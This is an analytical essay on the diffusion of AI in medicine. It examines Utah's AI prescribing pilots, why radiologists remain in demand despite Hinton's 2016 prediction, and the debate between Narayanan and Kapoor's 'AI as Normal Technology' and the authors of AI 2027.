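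Doctors objected to the pilot. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter complaining that the board had heard about the agreement only afterwards and asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day, noting in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that the board's role was advisory and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. Professional opposition therefore failed to stop the pilot, at least in a state whose government wanted it.

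Checking the AI's safety has taken longer than getting permission to use it. In results Utah released after five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, and in the remaining 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Without a doctor's check, about 6.5% of all requests would have led to a renewal that a doctor was not yet ready to approve. Some of those renewals would have been harmless. Doctors also thought that 31% of the cases the AI passed to them did not need their review.

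About three months after launch, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* from the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

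Since then, Utah has made the Doctronic pilot stricter while allowing more companies to take part in its experiment. It removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list. It also began to require 250 prescriptions in each drug group before that group could advance, rather than 250 in total. The first term was due to end in October 2026, and the state had to decide separately whether to extend it. That month Utah announced three more pilots, including Nolla's, in which AI can start a treatment as well as renew one. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

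Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot of AI acne prescriptions, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Doctors will check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent, for the next 400 patients afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. The pilot covers eight creams and gels whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so even this permissive state is starting with treatments for which a mistake would do little harm.

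Utah supports the reply on one important point, since a willing government removed a legal barrier to autonomous prescribing within two years of passing the law that let it do so. But much of the safety testing still had to be done, and federal law and patients' right to sue did not change. The removal also applied to only a few named companies in one state. Governments can also add barriers, and about 40 states have passed laws on how far providers may use AI in clinical care.

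## Radiology as the standard example

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, come up in almost every argument about AI and jobs. Their work looks ideal for AI because it starts from digital images and much of it is spotting patterns. Yet ten years after a leading AI researcher advised people to stop training as radiologists, American hospitals cannot hire enough of them. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) says this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will take decades to transform most fields. Other writers take it as a sign that AI will not replace many workers. The same evidence need not support both claims, since the first is about how fast AI spreads and the second is about employment.

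### What Hinton predicted

At a Toronto conference on machine learning in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the method behind the new image-recognition systems, would do better than radiologists. The forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* gives a lightly paraphrased version in which he added that it might take ten years, but that there were plenty of radiologists already.

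The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was well placed to predict that AI would take over the task of diagnosis, but whether to stop training radiologists also depends on what else they do, whether hospitals are allowed to do without them, and how many scans patients will want. The advice had some logic, because American radiologists often spend five or six years in residency. A doctor who started in 2016 would have finished at about the time Hinton expected AI to overtake radiologists.

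Hinton did not say how many radiologists would lose their jobs. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* reports that he expected computers to replace radiologists within five years, but he said that they would outperform radiologists, and that this might take ten years. Still, his comparison of radiologists to a coyote already over the edge of a cliff leaves little doubt that he thought the profession was doomed.

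Even the longer deadline has now passed. The prediction came true almost at once on one narrow task. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, by Deena Mousa, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Nobody has shown that a model can outperform radiologists across the full range of images they read.

Hinton has since explained the error in two ways. He told Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports his estimate that he was off by a factor of about three, which would turn five years into fifteen and move the date to 2031. In March 2026 he gave an economic explanation instead. "Healthcare is a very elastic market," he told Warr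 (2026), in *Healthcare Is AI’s Hardest Test*, meaning that if health workers could do ten times as much, people would get ten times as much care. This second explanation matters only if AI has already saved radiologists a lot of work, because if the technology is running late, the delay is enough to explain why they still have jobs.

### Jobs, pay and scans since 2016

The table combines US figures from Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026) with Mousa's count of US training places.

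| Measure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Active radiologists | – | Up about 10% in ten years |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025 | Up 9% in a year |
| Job postings | 7,469 in May 2026 | – |
| Postings open for more than 60 days | 1,470 in May 2026 | – |
| Residency places offered | 1,208 in 2025, a record | Up 4% in a year |
| Caseload | – | Up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 |

The growth in the number of radiologists is modest and hard to confirm. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that 31,960 people work as radiologists, with a relative standard error of 5.2%, so the true number could be 10% higher or lower. That margin is as large as the decade's growth. Lohr's main example, the Mayo Clinic, has expanded its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to more than 400. The profession as a whole has grown far more slowly, so Mayo's increase probably reflects its own growth more than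 a national trend.

Headcount is also a poor measure of demand for radiologists. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* (Ben_West, 2025) points out that the United States limits the supply of radiologists, so weaker demand would probably lower their pay before it reduced their number. Their pay has risen. Mousa gives an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. (Her figure probably comes from the survey a year before the one in the table, since a 9% rise would take it to about $567,000.) Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same period, so inflation accounts for most of the increase, but radiologists' pay still rose in real terms.

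Forecasters expect the number of radiologists to grow slowly. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* cites an American College of Radiology forecast of 26% more radiologists in 30 years, or about 0.8% a year. The government projections in WageDex's *Career Outlook* are lower, at 2.7% for the decade to 2034, or about 0.3% a year.

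### AI reads only part of what radiologists read

Most radiology models look for one finding in one kind of image, such as nodules in a chest CT scan. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans that American radiologists read. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* describes a demonstration in which software found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away in the neighbouring bone. The company's representative admitted that nobody had trained the software to find the second fracture.

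Software that detects only some conditions does not save radiologists much time. Even if it reliably finds blood clots in the lungs, a radiologist still has to check the same scan for tumours, infections and broken ribs. The work shrinks substantially only when the software can clear a whole scan, or when the scan is used to look for just one condition, as a screening mammogram more or less is.

Many models are also less accurate outside the hospital that supplied their training data. Mousa reports drops of up to 20 percentage points on scans from elsewhere. Among the models from 2024 whose developers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI, which republished her article, had tested many such products and thought today's software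 for finding lung nodules was barely better than a 2002 version. This is one person's experience, but finding nodules is a task that should suit AI well.

Some hospital leaders disagree. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". The article rejects this but accepts that the economics may be compelling. Those who agree with Katz cite screening mammography, where narrow software can answer most of the clinical question, so their evidence does not extend to the rest of radiology.

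If narrow coverage is the main reason radiologists remain, their survival reflects a lack of capability rather than friction.

### Work between the tasks

A more familiar explanation is that reading images is only part of the job. A 2012 study cited by Mousa found that staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Gans and his co-authors made a similar point in their book *Prediction Machines*, listing five roles that people would keep for at least a while, including choosing which image to take and overriding the software when they have information it lacks.

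The 36% figure may be out of date. Another of Mousa's readers objects that many radiologists now work remotely and have almost no contact with patients and little with other doctors. People also overestimate how many radiologists operate on patients. According to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026), half of radiologists did no work related to image-guided procedures in 2023, up from a third in 2008. Such procedures made up most of the work for only about 9% of all radiologists, or 18.5% of the half who did any.

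Narayanan proposed a subtler version in a 2025 post, reproduced in Second Thoughts' *Short Takes #2*. As far as he could tell, researchers had not identified a single task at which radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists was growing. He concluded that economists may be wrong to treat a job as a bundle of tasks. He suggested, crediting the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, that the hardest parts of a job to automate lie at the boundaries between tasks, so dividing the job into tasks leaves them out. He thinks most people would deny that their own job is just a list of tasks but readily believe it of jobs they know less well.

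Suppose a radiologist looking for a kidney stone notices a faint shadow on the liver. She may compare it with an old scan, read the surgeon's notes, or phone the ward to ask about the patient's weight. AI might do each of these well on request. It is harder to test whether AI can decide which of them are needed and when to stop.

If Narayanan is right, no score on a benchmark of separate tasks can show that AI is ready to replace a radiologist. But the argument is hard to test, because any skill that researchers isolate becomes a task and stops counting as boundary work. A fairer test would give an AI system a radiologist's whole shift, interruptions included, and record how often someone had to step in. Until someone runs that test, the growth in jobs is weak support for the argument, since the other explanations predict it too. Second Thoughts also suggests that humans may do better at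 messy work nobody has studied, but gives more weight to the possibility that heavy use of AI is confined to a few early adopters.

### A doctor's signature

American rules also keep radiologists in their jobs. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Mousa adds that malpractice insurers often cover only reports that a physician has reviewed, and that one offers an "Absolute AI Exclusion" clause. The FDA also has stricter requirements for software that works on its own, which must be shown to reject blurry or unfamiliar images.

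These rules explain why hospitals still employ some radiologists, but not why they want more. A hospital could comply by having a radiologist approve AI reports. If checking a report took one minute and reading a scan took ten, each radiologist could sign many more reports, and the hospital would need fewer radiologists for the same number of scans. So a signature rule can explain rising employment only if checking takes nearly as long as reading, or if the number of scans is growing.

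### Cheaper reading and more scans

When people use a resource more efficiently, they sometimes use so much more of it that total consumption rises, an effect known as the *Jevons paradox*. Hinton's explanation requires something close to this. Let V be the number of scans a year, t the hours of a radiologist's work per scan, and H the hours one radiologist works in a year. The number of radiologists needed is

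N = Vt / H.

A hypothetical region has 1 million scans a year, and each takes a radiologist half an hour. If each radiologist works 2,000 hours a year, the region needs 250 radiologists. If AI cuts the time per scan to 15 minutes, it needs 125. To keep all 250 employed, the number of scans would have to double to 2 million.

The answer changes if AI speeds up only the reading. The table uses the 36% from the 2012 study, and the other assumptions are invented.

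| Effect of AI | Rise in scans that keeps employment constant |
|---|---|
| Halves all of a radiologist's work per scan | 100% |
| Halves reading (36% of work), and other work grows in step with scans | 22% |
| Halves reading, and other work stays fixed however many scans there are | 100% |
| Saves one hour of a ten-hour shift | 11% |

In the second row, work per scan falls to 82% of its old level, so the number of scans must rise by about 22% (1/0.82 ≈ 1.22) to fill the hours saved. In the third, extra scans add only reading time, so the number of scans must double.

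Economists call demand *elastic* when a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by more than 1%. Suppose radiologists' work makes up 30% of the price of a scan, another invented figure. Halving it cuts the price by 15%, and for such a cut to double the number of scans, the elasticity would have to be

ln 2 / −ln 0.85 ≈ 4.3.

That is a very strong response to price. But insured patients pay little of the price, and doctors may order more scans because the results come back sooner.

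This seems to have happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Mousa reports that radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose within a year by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT. The median wait for an X-ray report on patients discharged from emergency departments fell from 76 hours to 38 after departments went digital. From 2000 to 2008, imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, and she found no layoffs of radiologists. A 60% increase in imaging would more than offset the 27% productivity gain for X-rays but not the 98% gain for CT, though CT use probably grew faster than the average. Scanners also improved during those years, so the switch to digital images was not the only cause.

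AI has not yet saved radiologists enough work to test Hinton's explanation in this way. If it had halved their work per scan since 2018, a 25% larger caseload would have required 37.5% fewer radiologists. The reported savings are smaller. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that his company's software saves radiologists nearly an hour per shift. On the table's assumption of a ten-hour shift, 11% more scans would offset that saving, and an ageing population and wider insurance coverage could account for the increase without AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that AI has also increased demand by making scans cheaper and faster to produce, but does not estimate by how much. Second Thoughts mentions a doubt that demand for radiology is elastic at all.

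Even if demand is elastic, someone has to take the additional scans. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, the staff who carry out X-rays and CT scans. That is roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labour market of its size, and employers there made about one hire for every four job postings. Reading scans faster doesn't relieve that shortage, so imaging could not grow tenfold for a long time even if patients wanted it.

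### Can radiology stand for other jobs?

Gans compares radiologists to the canaries that miners once used to detect toxic gas. A canary might die of something else, but if it lived, the air was safe. Radiology was clearly at risk from AI and is thriving, so he is more confident that AI will not displace people elsewhere.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben_West disputes this step. He argues that radiologists are protected because patients may not legally use AI in place of a radiologist, providers may not bill for an AI radiologist, and malpractice insurance does not cover one. To check the first two claims, he asked GPT-5.1 to pick ten AI radiology products at random and verified each one himself. Patients could not legally use any of them. One had a billing code, but providers could bill for it only together with human work. Judging by the billing evidence, this was presumably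 HeartFlow's heart scan analysis.

Ten products is such a small sample that, even if it were truly random, finding none that patients can use would be compatible with patients being allowed to use up to a quarter of all such products. A language model asked to choose at random probably also favours well-known names. More importantly, some of the products would not replace a radiologist even if anyone could buy them. Caption Guidance helps staff take ultrasound images, and SubtlePET improves the quality of PET scans.

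A commenter called titotal replied that it was never plausible for AI to replace radiologists by being sold directly to patients, since patients would still go to a hospital for the scan. Titotal thought the real threat to radiologists would be hospitals sending the images to an AI company. Ben_West answered that the key issue is whether the user has a licence. The first product on his list looks for strokes, and the FDA authorised it only for neurovascular specialists and people with similar training. He was unsure whether that could include the technologists who take the scans, but doubted that a hospital would risk a lawsuit to find out.

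Titotal also suggested that regulators may restrict a product because it does not work well enough. In that case the law is partly a result of weak capability, and counting the two as separate causes exaggerates the friction. Ben_West largely conceded this. He agreed that the products are probably not more clearly safe and effective than glasses, which Americans also cannot get without a professional's examination, and added that this is a very high bar. His concession weakens his argument about the FDA more than his argument about payment, because Medicare requires a physician's reading however accurate the software is.

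Another commenter, NickLaing, agrees that professional gatekeeping protects radiologists, but he expects other workers to resist just as hard once AI threatens their livelihoods. He cites Hollywood and drivers as early examples. If he is right, radiology is a better guide to other jobs than Ben_West suggests, though for political rather than technical reasons.

Ben_West's objection to the canary argument holds even if his sample is weak. Radiologists' continued employment should reassure other workers only if similar rules protect those workers, or if AI's limits would have kept radiologists employed without such rules. The employment record cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of AI's limits, because the software has been narrow and the rules have been in place throughout.

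### What employment figures can show about diffusion

A tool can spread through a profession without reducing the number of people in it. AuntMinnie reports that about half of American radiologists use AI in some way. Lohr found more than 250 AI models in use at the Mayo Clinic, where radiology was among the heaviest users and its staff was growing. Software that puts the most urgent scans first can help patients without shortening any reading, so the same number of radiologists is still needed. Rising employment is therefore equally consistent with few radiologists using AI and with most of them using it but saving little time.

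Employment figures and scan volumes together put an upper limit on how much labour AI can have saved. If the 25% rise in caseload is a national total, and the number of radiologists grew by about 7% over the same seven years, each radiologist handled about 17% more scans and spent about 14% less time per scan. If the 25% is per radiologist, time per scan fell by 20%. Both estimates assume that working hours and the mix of scans did not change. AI probably accounts for only part of the time saved, because Chang describes radiologists burning out as their workloads grow, and some of the speed may come from working harder.

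Employment figures would not show an improvement in accuracy. If AI helped radiologists find more cancers in the same amount of time, patients might benefit without any change in employment trends. Measuring diffusion would require records of how many scans AI helps interpret, how long radiologists spend on each of those scans, and how often the AI changes the report.

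## The "AI as normal technology" argument, premise by premise

In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine learning conference in Seoul that radiologists are enthusiastically adopting AI while their numbers grow. The talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), defends a broader argument that he and Kapoor first made in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the economy.

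Narayanan and Kapoor describe the essay as a worldview rather than a proof, and they put no probabilities on their predictions. Their case for slow economic effects seems to need these steps:

1. AI affects people and the economy when they use it, not when laboratories develop it.
2. Where mistakes are costly, AI spreads slowly because someone first has to establish that it is safe.
3. Regulators and organisations enforce that limit.
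4. Better models do not remove it.
5. Even where mistakes are cheap, organisations take a long time to change how they work.
6. So AI's large economic effects will take decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses only two examples from medicine: Epic's sepsis predictor, a product that failed, and the FDA, a strict regulator. Its estimate of "decades" comes from the history of factories, so a reader could reject everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about hospitals and still accept most of their conclusion.

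### Effects that arrive before use

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological". That description best fits the first step of their argument. GPT-4o could not help patients in Nairobi until Penda had built a product with it and clinicians had read the alerts.

Expectations about AI can affect the economy before the technology is adopted, though they cannot make patients healthier. AI as Normal Technology's June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had actually introduced. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI replacing jobs. But people whose employers acted on those stories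 still lost their jobs. Similarly, if medical students had followed Hinton's 2016 advice, the shortage of radiologists would now be worse, regardless of how well the software worked.

### About 50 prediction systems

For an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors compiled a list of about 50 systems that use machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or outcomes. The systems predict, for example, who will commit a crime, how risky an insurance customer is, and which children are in danger of maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression, which weights a few hand-picked factors and adds them up. Few used random forests, which combine many decision trees, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

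Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion in these areas lags decades behind innovation. They think safety is a major reason, because testers cannot easily anticipate every condition in which a complicated model will have to work.

The list supports a narrower conclusion, that public agencies and insurers were slow to replace one kind of software with another. Random forests date from 2001, so their rarity does suggest a lag of about two decades, but the absence of transformers, which date from 2017, could show a lag of only a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the applications themselves have proliferated, so these organizations were evidently willing to let software influence serious decisions about people.

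Agencies may have had little reason to replace their old regression models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will not predict some events, such as elections, much better than trained people can, because chance plays so large a part in them. If the same is true of reoffending, a court that keeps its old regression loses hardly any accuracy, and safety need not be a reason for keeping it. A list of methods cannot show why agencies chose them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that more empirical work on the lag and its causes would help.

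### A poor product that spread quickly

"AI as Normal Technology" uses Epic's sepsis predictor as its main example of why safety slows AI down. It attributes the tool's failure to errors that are hard to catch in complex models with unconstrained inputs. The inputs were certainly a problem, because they included antibiotic orders, which showed that clinicians already suspected sepsis. But the model wasn't complex. Wong and colleagues, who evaluated it at Michigan in 2021, describe it as a form of regression, so it belongs with the simple methods that dominate the list of 50.

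Hospitals also did not wait for proof of safety. Hundreds had the model before the Michigan study appeared. That experience does not seem to have made them cautious about the second version, which 731 were using by August 2025, before the study that tested it across four health systems came out. Some hospitals may have checked it privately first, as Mass General Brigham did. Even so, the poor first version and the better second one both seem to have spread fast.

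Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that installing an alarm is only deployment, and that a model has not really diffused if staff ignore its alerts. That may be true of Michigan, where doctors had usually acted before the alarm went off. But the sepsis predictor would then be a useless product, and a theory of safety limits would not be needed to explain why doctors ignore its alerts.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a description, a prediction and a prescription, and this case is better evidence for the prescription than for the prediction. The developer's own tests missed faults that an independent check found three years later. That is a good reason for hospitals to move slowly, though in this case they didn't.

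### Which uses safety slows down

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, regulation often enforces the safety limit. They mention the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the EU AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems. Their claim describes autonomous software in American medicine well. The AI eye exam needed clearance, and Utah had to waive its own rules before Doctronic could renew a prescription. The claim describes assistive software less well, because AI scribes and reference chatbots mostly fall outside the FDA's definition of a device.

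Stanford HAI reports that AI scribes are spreading across health systems. This fits the argument, which predicts slow diffusion for high-consequence tasks. A doctor who reads and signs a draft note will usually catch a mistake in it, so a hospital can try a scribe without first proving that it never makes mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't object to doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion, since even unreliable AI can help people find errors. But they expect malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation to stop doctors from letting AI make the decision.

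On this account, safety concerns limit how doctors use AI more than how soon they start. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it weakens the claim that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

Reference chatbots are harder to reconcile with the argument, because they have spread fastest of all and a wrong summary can lead to a wrong prescription. It would be fairer to grade each use before looking at the adoption figures, by how much harm a plausible error could do and who would catch it. If a defender of the argument could instead infer that a tool is low-consequence because it spread quickly, no fast-spreading tool could ever count against the argument. Graded by potential harm and oversight, a summary of drug treatments is fairly consequential, and the only person who would catch an error is a busy doctor who may not check the source.

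The medical evidence therefore supports a more limited premise, that AI spreads slowly where an error could do serious harm and no professional reviews each case.

### Whether better models help

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI's impact would be slow even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improve by practising repeatedly and learning from the results. AlphaZero needed only a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much more each new version could drive than the last. Medical AI faces the same problem, since nobody may let it harm large numbers of patients in order to learn. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan adds that new treatments need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of people, and that more computing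 in a laboratory can't replace those trials.

He also reports measurements that complicate the argument. His team tested models that three leading AI companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an AI agent with 70% accuracy did the same 70% of its tasks correctly every time, a hospital could give it only those tasks. If it instead had a 30% chance of failing at any task on any day, it would be useless there without supervision.

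Narayanan says that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings and running automatically. Medicine fits this quite well. The AI eye exam is automatic and high-stakes but does only one job, while a reference chatbot can answer almost any medical question but leaves the decision to a doctor.

Yet unreliability is a fault in the software, and Narayanan hopes that it will diminish and make automation easier. If doctors check every prescription because models are unreliable, better models would remove part of the limit, contrary to the fourth step. The 2025 essay and the 2026 measurements can both be right, because outside limits and weak models can delay AI at the same time. But forecasters need to know how much of the delay each one causes, since only the delay from outside limits would remain if models improved rapidly.

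Better AI removes some obstacles to its use in medicine but not others. Epic's second model gave earlier warnings than the first because it was a better model, and safer systems pass a fixed safety test sooner. But Medicare's fee rules and the long wait to count interval cancers stay the same however good the software becomes.

### Forty years of electric factories

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on Paul David's study of electrification to argue that organisations change slowly. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, electric power was still, in the phrase they quote, "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

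In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned a system of gears and belts that carried power to every machine. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and left the rest of the factory alone, which saved little. Electricity's main advantage was that it could deliver power wherever it was needed, and the large gains came once owners used this. Machines no longer had to stand within reach of the belts, so owners could arrange the whole building around the production line. The new layout also gave workers more autonomy, so firms had to hire and train them differently, and each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

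In his 2026 talk, Narayanan uses this history to question the idea of AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for human workers.

Something similar happened on a small scale in breast screening. American clinics became no more accurate when they added computer-aided detection to their existing routine, while the MASAI trial in Sweden reorganised how mammograms were read and cut the workload by 44%. MASAI also used newer software, so the difference can't all be attributed to the reorganisation, but the comparison supports David's mechanism.

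The comparison with electricity gives less support to the 40 years. A screening programme can change its reading rules without putting up a new building, and the MASAI trial used its new workflow from the first day. Reorganising a whole health system would take much longer, but the history of factories can't be used to work out how many years. The starting date is also uncertain. Forty years from the revival of neural networks in 2012 would end in 2052, and 40 years from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would end in 2062. Narayanan and Kapoor give neither date. They add that computers and the internet also took several decades to go through the same process, so their case does not depend on electricity alone.

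For evidence about AI itself, they cite a study from August 2024, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI but used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the gain by the hours shows that it assumed AI makes people about 25% more productive while they are using it:

0.125 / 0.5 = 0.875 / 3.5 = 0.25.

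On the same assumption, using AI for half of all working hours would raise productivity by 12.5%. The number of users matters much less than the number of hours they use AI. But these figures are two years old, and use by doctors, at least, has grown quickly since.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay on software engineers updates this part of the argument. They accept that adoption in software has been "exceptionally rapid" and that few regulations restrict it. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more software releases. They explain that AI speeds up coding, but people still have to decide what to build and answer for what they deliver. They do not expect better models to remove either responsibility, partly because societies can choose to keep people accountable.

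A doctor's work divides in much the same way. An AI scribe can write the note in seconds, but the doctor still has to decide on the treatment and take responsibility for it.

### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answered the essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative adopters, and that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads.

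The reply treats sepsis predictors as outdated technology from the 2010s. To adopt one, a hospital's medical director had to sit through long meetings, pay an AI company millions of dollars, hire people to connect the software to the hospital's records and send doctors on training courses. A language model needs none of this because it is general enough, and similar enough to a person, to fit into existing work. A doctor can type in a treatment plan and ask whether anything is missing. Scott Alexander, a doctor, reports that he and a growing number of his colleagues do this regularly.

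This explains the contrast between reference chatbots and the AI eye exam better than anything in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. But some of the reply's medical claims are weak. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, but the study seems to have sampled only doctors who already used language models, so it doesn't measure how common that use is among all doctors. In the AMA's November 2024 survey, 12% of physicians used AI for assistive diagnosis. The AI Futures Project also says there are still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of Epic's second model or the fall in deaths that Cleveland Clinic and UC San Diego reported.

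Hospitals hardly matter to the *AI 2027* scenario, whose most important adopters are the AI laboratories themselves, the government and the military. The reply cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million of Defense Department contracts with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow institutions applies poorly to these adopters. Their original essay explicitly excludes military AI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, add that they do not rely on slow diffusion when they discuss misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt AI.

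The *AI 2027* team also disputes the comparison with self-driving cars. Some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so the team concludes that software took two decades because it learned inefficiently from data. The team sees no reason why future AI should learn less efficiently than a teenager.

That may well be right about learning, but it doesn't tell us how long it takes to convince anyone else that the system has learned. A state can license a teenager after a short test because it already knows roughly how often new drivers crash, but it has no such record for a new kind of AI doctor. Even if the system learned medicine from a single textbook, a regulator would still need thousands of cases to rule out a rare but serious error.

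### Narayanan and Kapoor's response

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that Alexander's reply mostly talked past them, because the disagreements he treated as central, such as recursive self-improvement, were not central for them. They declined to answer it point by point. They commented only briefly on the speed of diffusion, repeating their general complaint that adoption statistics often leave out how long people use AI and what they use it for.

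Narayanan and Kapoor offer an explanation of why AI seems to be spreading so fast. In the 1990s people came to the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and connections improved, and they learned to use it along the way. Today a new AI capability reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think diffusion feels dramatically faster than it is.

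This addresses the adoption figures but not the claim that aggressive adopters set the pace. That depends on whether they can take over other people's work. A software company that uses AI well can win its rivals' customers all over the world, but a clinic can mostly treat only patients who live nearby, so clinics elsewhere can carry on as before. Online services such as Doctronic weaken that protection, because one company can serve a whole state once the law allows it.

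### What the two sides agree on

Later that year Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the *AI 2027* authors in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a July 2025 workshop where people from both camps looked for near-term predictions they strongly disagreed about and, to their surprise, found none.

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. Strong AGI here means AI systems that learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, both sides expect industries to hand tasks over to AI slowly, as they come to trust its reliability and build the workflows it needs. This is quite a concession from the *AI 2027* side, given its earlier emphasis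 on how fast AI was spreading.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They don't expect this. They think developers cannot create strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because the systems would have to learn from real-world use, which takes time. The subtitle of Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the same possibility: "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?" Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI.

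Both sides expect today's AI to spread gradually, so medicine's record so far can't be used to tell which side is right. Both would have been surprised if the eye exam had reached half of all patients by 2023.

The joint statement repeats Narayanan and Kapoor's admission that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan similarly said in July 2026 that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He added that he is not very worried about this, because no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

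The admission matters for the step about better models, because recursive self-improvement would make no difference to the argument if outside limits held at every level of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it might make a difference, which means that sufficiently capable AI could overcome those limits. Hospitals cannot show how capable it would need to be, because they have only dealt with AI below that level.

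### What would count against the argument

Critics could fairly complain that the argument fits any outcome. Slow adoption supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but if a tool spreads fast, they can still say that people have access to it but hardly use it, that the use is low-risk, or that organisations have yet to adapt. They wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. In June 2026 they described software engineers' adoption of AI as exceptionally rapid, and in July Narayanan said that adaptation, the slowest stage, had not really started even in that field.

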